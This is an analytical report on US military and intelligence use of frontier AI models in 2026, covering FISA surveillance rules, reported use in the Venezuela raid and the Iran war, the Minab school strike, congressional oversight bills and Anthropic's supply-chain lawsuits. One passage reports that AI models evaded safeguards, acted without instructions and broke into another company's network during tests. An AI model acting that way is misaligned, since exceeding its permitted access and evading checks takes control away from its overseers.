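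Campaigners want broader definitions. Restore The Fourth, a civil liberties group, wants reform bills to address each time a government-contracted model takes in an American's communications (*Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead*). That would cover the overnight reading, but it would also create an enormous number of recorded events. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that, because of the FBI's "creative interpretations", Congress should redefine "query" to cover any search meant to find information about Americans. This would catch the question about suppliers in the United States, but it might miss the standing instruction if the analyst worded it to look for suppliers anywhere.

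The US federal government's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) classes connecting a model to collected data as "augmentation" and applies the existing rules on querying and sharing that data where relevant. Agencies should first coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI if the data comes from foreign intelligence surveillance. A prompt that returns only what an agency already holds is generally not new collection. For prompts designed to return information about Americans, agencies without stricter rules of their own should consider "what documentation, if any, is appropriate". This is much weaker than the statutory duty to record each search term about an American, so the record-keeping required depends heavily on whether a prompt is legally a query.

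Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that the guidance goes wrong when an agency trains a model on its own data. The old rules were written for separate records that staff can search for and delete, whereas training changes a model's weights and leaves no stored copy of the document. Feldman predicts that cautious agencies will therefore avoid training models themselves and buy commercial ones that they cannot inspect, and proposes exempting models with verifiable privacy protections. The argument is fairly strong for training, although models sometimes memorize and repeat passages, a risk Feldman considers manageable. It has little bearing on the Ohio case, where the messages stay in an ordinary database and the agency can log everything the model retrieves.

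ODNI has recognized the gap in ICD 505, which states that using AI to analyze data about Americans "requires additional guidance" and orders the intelligence community's chief AI officer to write it. No public version has been found. Government lawyers were supposed to review the interim guidance every six months, but Feldman found no published revision. Such guidance would deal with legal definitions and need not reveal whom the agencies watch, and the 2024 version was unclassified.

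Congress could settle the definition if it renews Section 702, which expired on 12 June 2026. Collection continues under a one-year certification that the surveillance court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The intelligence chiefs want Congress to renew the law, while civil liberties groups want agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to put a renewal in the annual defense bill. A warrant rule that applies only when someone enters an American's name would protect the machinist from the analyst's first search, but not from the overnight list.

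## What is known of the models' use in Venezuela and Iran

American forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and on 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Journalists, relying mostly on anonymous officials, reported that the US military used Claude in both operations. According to Fox News, the military has publicly confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in Iran and says that humans make the final decisions.

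### The capture of Maduro

On 13 February, the Wall Street Journal reported that Claude was used in the Venezuela raid, citing people familiar with the matter, who said the military had access to the model through Palantir. Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) repeated this report but could not verify it. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the military used Claude during the operation itself as well as in the preparations. They may be the same people who spoke to the Journal. Axios could not determine what Claude did or whether the military had access to it through Palantir.

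Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, added that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, but he thinks it played "no meaningful role". People at Palantir had told him that language models usually make up 10 to 20 percent of a custom application and often serve only to make it easier to use. That share is a poor measure of influence, since a search tool can be a small part of a program and still determine which report an officer reads. But nothing public shows that Claude affected the outcome.

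Some coverage, including Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, noted that Anthropic's public usage policy forbids facilitating violence. But the Pentagon had its own terms, so the raid did not necessarily breach Anthropic's rules. The best-known prohibitions in those terms, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, would not cover a raid by soldiers in Caracas. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its policy. The company cannot see how the military uses Claude, so its confidence presumably came from what its partners and the Pentagon told it.

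The two sides disagree about what Anthropic asked afterward. A senior Pentagon official gave Albergotti the most detailed version. In that account, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a Palantir executive soon afterward, at one of the companies' regular check-ins. The executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved, and told the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, gave a similar account under his own name on a podcast in March. He wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one", and took the worry to Hegseth, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026).

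Anthropic called the account of the exchange with Palantir "false". It said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". A month after the first reports, Fortune (2026) found that the two sides still disagreed about what had started their dispute.

Anthropic's exception for routine discussions is broad enough to cover a question at a check-in, so the disagreement may be mostly about tone. Michael is the only named official who describes the inquiry in these reports, and he says the Pentagon heard of it from Palantir. The claim that Anthropic disapproved therefore depends on the impression of one unnamed executive. Any notes of the meeting would belong to two private companies, which could probably disclose what Anthropic asked without revealing how the soldiers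 carried out the raid.

The contract dispute dated from the previous fall, so the inquiry cannot have started it. But the inquiry gave officials a concrete case to worry about. The D.C. Circuit's majority later cited a disagreement over an operation abroad against Anthropic, probably referring to this inquiry.

### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran lasted 108 days, until 15 June, according to Gizmodo's *Using Grok to Bomb Iran and the Twisted Dream of Causing Death*. The most repeated claim about AI in the war is that it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Reports differ on which software helped. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* credits Claude, working mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior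 officials as saying the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

The New York Times was more careful about Claude. Its article, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, says Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Maven also contains image recognition and other tools that are older than any frontier model, so the number of strikes doesn't measure Claude's contribution. It also reflects how fast the military bombed, which may have little to do with how fast it chose the targets, since planners could have prepared many of them years earlier.

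Palantir has openly taken credit. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, predicted in a Bloomberg interview excerpted by Democracy Now! that people would look back on the war as the first large-scale combat operation really driven by such technology. Sankar had a commercial interest in the claim, but he was one of the few people who spoke under their own names.

According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which ran the war, used Claude for purposes that included "target identification". That phrase could mean finding a launcher in a photograph, matching a commander's name to an address, or proposing a building for attack. President Trump's order allowed the use of Claude in Iran, because the Pentagon's six-month phase-out had barely begun, though several publications, including *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026),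 stressed that it came after the ban. The claim that Claude was used in Iran has more official support than most claims about these operations, since the Pentagon's AI chief acknowledged in mid-March that Anthropic products were in use there.

### From raw intelligence to a strike

A language model can help at almost every stage of choosing a target without making the choice. For example, after satellites photograph a naval compound, image-recognition software might mark the buildings and vehicles. Analysts would then compare the pictures with intercepted messages and older reports, and enter each building in a database with its coordinates, purpose and the date someone last checked it. A language model can read the reports and draft these entries.

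Months later, a planner asks for every site connected with a naval unit. The model can turn the request into a database search, summarize the results and rank them by the commander's priorities. It can also draft the target package, the file that supports a proposed attack. Other software estimates which weapon would destroy the building and what else the blast would damage. Lawyers and intelligence officers review the file, and a commander approves it before a ship or aircraft fires.

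The database might still list a building as a barracks after it has become a school. If the model copies that entry into the target package, it repeats an existing mistake, as a clerk would have. If a newer report mentions the school and the model omits this from its summary, the model helps cause the strike. In a third case, the model's output includes a warning that the entry is ten years old, and the planner ignores it. In all three cases, the military would have used AI to select the school.

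Investigators could tell these cases apart using the system's logs, which should show the planner's queries, the records the model retrieved, its output and what the approving officers opened. They could also repeat the planning without the model and see whether the building still makes the list.

AI can contribute to a mistake even if everything it writes is accurate. If planners use it to propose ten times as many targets and the number of people checking them stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the attention. Human approval is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since a commander who makes the final decision using a file with a false label can still bomb a school.

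### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Intercept put the number of children killed at about 120. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

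By 11 March, a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026). In July, the Associated Press (2026) wrote that at least one American missile had hit the school but that the administration had not directly accepted blame. A US official told the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site.

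The best-documented part of the explanation is that the school had been separate from the neighboring Revolutionary Guard compound for years. The Washington Post and outside experts found from satellite images that builders had added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to the Post's article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the change could be seen without secret intelligence.

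The rest comes mainly from anonymous officials. According to Gizmodo, they told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command, and that investigators did "not yet fully understand" how the bad information was passed along. Three sources later told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets, which would mean that people overrode the software's warnings.

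Opinions differ about AI's share of the blame. The officials who spoke to the Times said investigators had looked at AI models and thought new technology an unlikely cause. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign also blamed humans. Both reports date from March, when the formal investigation had hardly begun. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Some later press accounts list over-reliance on AI among the causes.

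These reports are compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because the Defense Intelligence Agency's label was wrong, and staff could have trusted the recommendation because it came from a system that had just produced hundreds of others. This is an inference, and no published document shows how the school got onto the list. Even if Maven recommended it, Claude may not have been involved, because much of Maven runs without a language model.

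Critics have also cited the Pentagon's test results for Maven, which were already public in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. These figures measure whether the software can recognize an object in an image, whereas in Minab the military evidently knew there was a building but was wrong about what it was for.

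On the present evidence, the most likely main cause is an old, wrong label that nobody rechecked. AI may well have made people less likely to check it by speeding up the work around that step. The case that Claude made the error is very weak.

### The unpublished inquiry

An American general from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's investigation of the Iran school strike and submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. Central Command has held it since. On 19 May its commander said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress were still demanding the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon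 had not released them, and no release has come to light since.

One official explained the delay by saying that the military needed to look further into what had happened, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, according to CNN's report on KEYT. Officials have not given secrecy as the reason. The military had skipped the last stage of its usual intelligence review of a strike because the investigation was supposed to replace it. A source told CNN that this review could have served as evidence, though it would not have settled who was at fault.

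Much of the file must be classified, including the target database and the intelligence behind it. But in April 2016 Central Command published a redacted report on the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, less than seven months after the attack. More than nine months have passed since the Minab strike. The Pentagon has also declined to confirm or deny that AI had any role in the strike, as Futurism reported in March, although it has confirmed that it used AI in the war as a whole.

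### What the vendors know

When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. This is believable because Anthropic can see little of what happens on classified networks, so his answer is not evidence either way. Amodei also said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web. He can know that the Pentagon has agreed to this rule, but not whether it was followed in this strike.

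Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir is better placed than Anthropic to know, because it built Maven, the system planners used, and has staff who support it. But "no evidence" could mean either that Palantir examined the logs and found that Maven had worked properly, or that the Pentagon has not shown it the logs. Even if Maven worked properly, it could have passed on someone else's mistake.

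## What Congress has been told and what it has tried

On 6 July 2026, Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of its new AI agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", which was already in the press release. Classification should hinder Congress less than anyone else outside the executive branch, because its members have a legal right to secrets that reporters and most employees of the AI companies will never see.

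### Who in Congress may see what

Three committees in each chamber do most of the oversight. The armed services committees write the annual defense authorization act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. The appropriations committees decide how much money the Pentagon gets. The intelligence committees oversee the CIA and the other intelligence agencies, and the law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed". The NSA is both a Pentagon agency and an intelligence agency, so its use of Anthropic's Mythos model falls under both the armed services and intelligence committees.

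The more secret a program is, the fewer members of Congress hear about it. The Pentagon must report every year to the armed services and appropriations committees on its special access programs, which restrict access more tightly than a top secret clearance does. It must normally notify them 30 days before starting a new one. For the most sensitive programs, the defense secretary can limit the details to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The president can limit notice of an especially sensitive covert action to eight congressional leaders. Members often have to attend such briefings without aides, which makes it harder to scrutinize AI contracts because a good question may depend on a technical detail, such as who operates the filters around a model.

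Members learn other secrets from classified annexes to bills and reports, which they read in a secure room. Committee staff with clearances do much of this reading. A member's own aides often lack the necessary access, so a senator who sits on none of these committees may have nobody to help interpret a secret contract.

The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that this was protected. But the Senate and the House can punish their own members, and the protection does not cover a conversation with a reporter. Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Intelligence Committee, warned in 2011 that the government had a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, but would not say what it was. Two years later,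 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

A classified briefing can make a member of Congress less useful to the public, because the member must then avoid confirming even what a newspaper has already printed. Members therefore have good reason to ask for unclassified answers.

### The bodies that inform Congress

Few people on Capitol Hill could examine an AI system, so Congress depends on investigators elsewhere. The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified files across the department, but the defense secretary may block an inquiry that involves operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive matters. The inspector general must then tell the congressional committees within 30 days. A review of how Maven chose targets in Iran could easily fall under that power. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's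 inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. The dismissals gave their successors less reason to feel secure in using the same legal powers.

GAO works for Congress, and many of its auditors have clearances. It can examine secret Pentagon programs and give the committees a classified version of its findings. It has less leverage with the intelligence agencies, because it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Its right to inspect an AI developer's books also has gaps under other transaction agreements.

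The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could have helped only a little here, even with a quorum, because its main legal task is to review measures against terrorism. It could examine AI searches of intercepted messages but would have a weak claim to examine a contract for battle planning.

### The letters

Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, first wrote to Hegseth on 23 March, less than three weeks after the Pentagon notified Anthropic of its designations. In a July letter, she asked him ten questions about the eight agreements announced in May. She requested the full contracts, including changes proposed during the negotiations, and answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as practicable. Hegseth was not legally required to answer a letter from a minority senator.

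Warren asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to select targets and how it checks the results, whether it uses AI to analyze bulk data on Americans, and whether it plans to change Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. She also asked how it chooses a model for each task and what tests it runs to compare the models' accuracy. She pointed out that the Pentagon's May announcement gave only the number of users, prompts and agents as evidence of success.

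Warren also asked whether the agreements allow "incidental" surveillance, a term she used elsewhere in the letter for the commercial data the Pentagon buys. Intelligence agencies normally use it for Americans' messages that they pick up while targeting foreigners. An official could answer the question truthfully in the agencies' sense and reveal nothing about purchased data.

On 25 March six Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to the heads of companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI. The senators supported military use of commercial AI, but objected that Hegseth's January strategy did not address governance, meaning legal oversight and proper testing. They asked each company to tell them by 3 April which models it had supplied and at what classification levels, and offered to receive the answer by classified courier.

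Two of their questions were especially good because the answers would show whether developers can act on what their staff see inside military units. They asked how a company engineer with a security clearance could warn bosses without one about misuse, and whether any contract term stops the company from informing Congress. Asking a company also made sense because it can waive its own commercial confidentiality. But a company that had just seen the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic had an obvious reason to say as little as possible.

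Republican Senator Jim Banks also requested a staff briefing in March on a new Pentagon committee for advanced AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

In August lawmakers extended their complaints to the White House, calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc". The White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Some safety measures should be secret, because describing a weakness can help an attacker. But if the arrangements are informal, they may not be covered by the reporting laws that apply to contracts, and Congress would then learn of them only if someone chose to tell it.

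### What the Pentagon already had to report

Congress had required some of this information before the senators wrote. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defense act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed under Directive 3000.09.

The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees within 30 days when it waives the directive. The notice must be unclassified and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last, though a classified annex may contain more. This format is sensible because it lets members discuss the waiver in public without exposing how the weapon works. But the Pentagon need not send another notice if the waiver runs past its expected end, so a temporary exception could last for years.

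The directive may have changed, because President Trump's June memorandum on AI gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. If the Pentagon met that deadline, the committees were due to hear about the new version within 30 days, by early October.

Other duties in the fiscal 2026 act have later deadlines or are less specific. The act ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April to plan for much more capable systems and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027. At the end of June, no public document showed whether the committee existed, and the act does not require the Pentagon to announce it. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own.

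The act also created a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. The team has until June 2027 to write its method, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to complete the assessments. At the pace of the past two years, most of the models that replaced Claude will be obsolete by then. Assessments are required only for systems with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool with 40 users could go unassessed. Basumallik and colleagues also object that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

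### The defense bills for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next defense act on 10 June. Its rules on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the main text, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. Such records would greatly help anyone investigating a strike like the one in Minab. The draft would also ban AI from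 any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The surveillance rules are weaker, and Liang found them less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. The draft requires weapons to comply with Pentagon policy as well as the law, but the Pentagon can change its own policy. The draft would also have the office that tests major weapons check these systems under realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

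The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which the committee sent to the full Senate on 15 June, also has sections on competition in AI procurement, sources for AI outputs, reporting on other transaction agreements and guidance on declassification. Two more sections limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic. Congress often uses such limits to make officials finish overdue work. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) reports "plenty" of reporting requirements in the Senate version, along with travel restrictions that last until officials meet set objectives.

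The House version's section on autonomous weapons is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy, which would have to include a way to identify the commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee also wants Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning and target selection. The directive would then apply to software that only recommends targets, where frontier models are most likely to matter. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the proposal a "big change".

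Neither version had become law by mid-November. On 14 July, a motion to end debate on whether to take up the Senate bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 to 212. The vote ran mainly along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026), though the Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* had praised the committee's version as strong bipartisan work.

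Any of these provisions could still change or disappear, because the two chambers usually settle their differences in private negotiations near the end of the year. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. *Defense, 2027*, a November summary of the spending bill by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, still refers to the authorization act by the Senate draft's number.

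The spending bill was also unfinished. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is a draft for the committee's own use, dated 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. It would provide nearly $1.1 trillion. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with a list of critical areas that includes munitions, drones and shipbuilding but not AI. The omission is understandable, since the known payments for frontier models are a tiny part of the budget. For the same reason, the appropriations committees may not think to use their control over funding, the strongest power Congress has, to influence these purchases.

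### Two bills on incidents and dangerous uses

On 2 June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), the most demanding of the proposals described here. It would treat several uses of AI as "high-consequence", including support for lethal targeting, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and the analysis of individual Americans. Before the Pentagon could use an AI system for one of these in a real operation, an official of at least under secretary rank would have to confirm in writing that the system had passed realistic tests and a legal review and that it kept adequate logs.

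The Pentagon would also have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed each "category" of AI application, or within 48 hours afterward in an emergency. The notice would describe the mission, the tests, the safeguards and the people responsible. But if the Pentagon had already reported using Claude to support targeting, it might not have to send a new notice when it switched to Grok, even though the two models make different mistakes.

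Gillibrand's bill would close much of the surveillance gap left by "any lawful use." With some exceptions, such as cybersecurity, the Pentagon could not use AI to track a person in the United States, map that person's contacts or compile a dossier. The ban covers analyzing information as well as collecting it, so it would apply to data the Pentagon has bought. It could also apply to an overnight NSA search of intercepted messages that puts an American on a list of suspects. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee.

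Gillibrand then joined Banks, an Indiana Republican, on the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a narrower bill about the developers themselves. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 8 October 2026) describes the bill, which would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for large AI contractors. The contractors would have to disclose who can reach their model weights, what security measures they take, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete.

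A company would have 72 hours to report a serious security incident, such as the theft of its model weights, and seven days to report a major vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model. If a model broke into another company's network during a test, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's have done, the developer would probably have to tell the Pentagon within a week. The October reports, as Vincent describes them, go to the Pentagon. Gillibrand's June bill has the same two deadlines, but it would also require the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees within seven days.

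The October bill applies to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. It covers the main developers if that threshold counts contract ceilings, but if it counts only money committed, it might cover none of them under the July 2025 agreements, which began with about $2 million each. It could also miss a developer that supplies its model through Palantir or Amazon and has no large contract of its own.

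The bill has a better chance of becoming law than most. The Senate committee's defense draft already has a section with almost the same name, on "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance" for large AI contractors, so the October bill is probably a separate version of something the committee has approved. Banks presents the bill as protection against spies and thieves, while Gillibrand emphasizes the lack of guardrails. On its own, the bill would lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, but the idea could still become law as part of the defense act.

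### How much of it was classified

Warren's questions are a fair test of whether secrecy explains why Congress has not been told more. Some of the answers must be classified, such as which AI tools a command uses to find targets and how well they work against a particular enemy, but the armed services committees may still receive those answers in a closed session.

The Pentagon could answer many other questions without revealing secrets. It could say whether the eight contracts are identical, why it chose Reflection, whether its officials discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr., and whether other companies had turned it down. OpenAI has published parts of its contract, so at least some terms can be made public. There is also a precedent for answering the question about purchased data, because the Defense Intelligence Agency answered Wyden's question about phone location records in 2021.

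The Pentagon could probably publish each model's overall error rate from tests that compare models, unless that rate would show an enemy which tasks the models fail at.

Agencies have a weaker case for citing commercial confidentiality to Congress than to the public, because FOIA's exemptions, by the act's own terms, give them no authority to withhold information from Congress. But the Justice Department has long held that this rule applies only to Congress acting through its chambers and committees, and that a member who writes alone has no more right to records than any other person. A minority senator such as Warren can therefore meet the same refusals as a newspaper, although she has access to classified material that no newspaper could lawfully demand.

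### The case for confidentiality

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep parts of the agreements private. Publishing a contract that names the model and the network it runs on would help an enemy decide what to attack. Publishing a list of requests the model refuses could reveal which operations the model will slow down. Gillibrand accepts this point, and her bill would protect classified information, trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities that companies submit in their reports.

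Bargaining is another reason to keep the terms confidential. If suppliers could read contracts such as OpenAI's, each would ask for the best clause any other had won, and the Pentagon would find it harder to get a low price or broad permission to use the models. Drafts are even more sensitive, because officials will hesitate to propose anything unusual if a senator may publish it. Warren's request for terms "proposed during the negotiation processes" raises this problem. The quarrel over OpenAI's "minimal refusal rates" clause also shows how easily a draft can be mistaken for the final deal.

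These reasons justify withholding some passages from the public, but they do little to justify keeping the signed contracts from the committees, which routinely handle more dangerous secrets. The bargaining argument is also weaker for limits on surveillance, because those limits protect people outside the negotiations.

### Powers that Congress has not fully used

Congress created several of the gaps itself. It set the threshold for advance notice of a prototype agreement so high that none of the July 2025 agreements reached it. It also chose the 500-user minimum for assessing AI systems, and it created a steering committee without requiring the Pentagon to report that the committee had met.

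Congress could easily write a better rule by borrowing from the Senate's defense draft. One section would let the Pentagon hire a company to break into foreign computer networks and keep access to them. The Pentagon would have to tell the defense committees the company's name and the contract's scope and terms within ten days of signing, and report the start and end of each operation within 48 hours. This work is at least as secret as anything ChatGPT does on a military network. The same rule for frontier models would have given the committees the main facts Warren asked for, without their having to wait for a reply to a letter.

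Committees can also demand documents without a new law. Warren, Warner and their colleagues wrote letters because minority members cannot issue subpoenas on their own. The Republican chairs can lead their committees to subpoena the contracts, and they can hold back money the Pentagon wants until it hands them over. Often a chair only has to ask, since few officials want a quarrel with the people who write their budget.

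## The courts and Anthropic's lawsuits

Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, five days after it received notice of the two supply-chain risk designations. The government had to give the court the memorandum behind its decision, the emails from the negotiations and its letters to Congress. In August a district judge in California struck down one designation. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on nearly the same facts.

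### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had invoked two laws, which have different rules for court challenges. Under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, enacted in 2018, an excluded company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review the exclusion. The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, has no such rule. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Anthropic therefore challenged the designation under that law in an ordinary trial court, the Northern District of California, on the same day it petitioned the D.C. Circuit.

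The California case also covered President Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude and Hegseth's post forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 exclusion. Since either designation could keep Anthropic out of sensitive Pentagon work, the company had to win both cases to become eligible for all of it again.

The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar words, but the differences turned out to matter.

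| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what | A national security system | Information technology that the law covers |
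| With what result | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Who reviews it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit alone |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the terms "adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy, while "any person" and "manipulate" could describe a supplier with no hostile purpose. The legal website Just Security described § 3252 as a narrow power to override normal contracting rules for the military's most sensitive systems, and warned against using it to settle an ideological dispute.

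### The March injunction in California

Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, suspending the § 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's post until she could decide the case. *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that she thought Anthropic was likely to win on its statutory, free speech and due process claims.

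Lin called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. She was particularly struck by the reach of Hegseth's post, which, read literally, barred a company from being a defense contractor if its customer-service chatbot ran on Claude. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to other suppliers by lawful means.

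Government lawyers had by then narrowed the designation considerably. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, they told Lin that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system, though the Pentagon could forbid this separately. This concession fits poorly with a fear of sabotage, because a tool that writes a weapon system's code could put a hidden flaw in it.

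### The August ruling on the statute and the record

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She read § 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacks. Emil Michael had argued in a memorandum that Anthropic's contract terms met the legal definition because they gave the company "an operational veto". Lin answered that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on terms, however stubbornly.

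The government then argued that Anthropic's public hostility showed it might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin could find no explanation of how the Pentagon inferred a risk of sabotage from that hostility. Justice Department lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That concern, if valid, applies equally to Grok and ChatGPT.

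Much of the ruling concerns how the Pentagon made the decision. Michael wrote the risk assessment only after Hegseth had announced the designation, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California inferred that officials had written the reasons to fit a decision already made. Pentagon rules also require the assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He said reorganizations in 2025 had moved the task to his office, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule.

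The government's reasons also changed during the lawsuit. In a sworn statement of 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the danger of new versions. The government also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon's account of its deal with OpenAI contained "straight up lies". But the article that published the memo was dated 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, so the memo is very unlikely to have influenced him.

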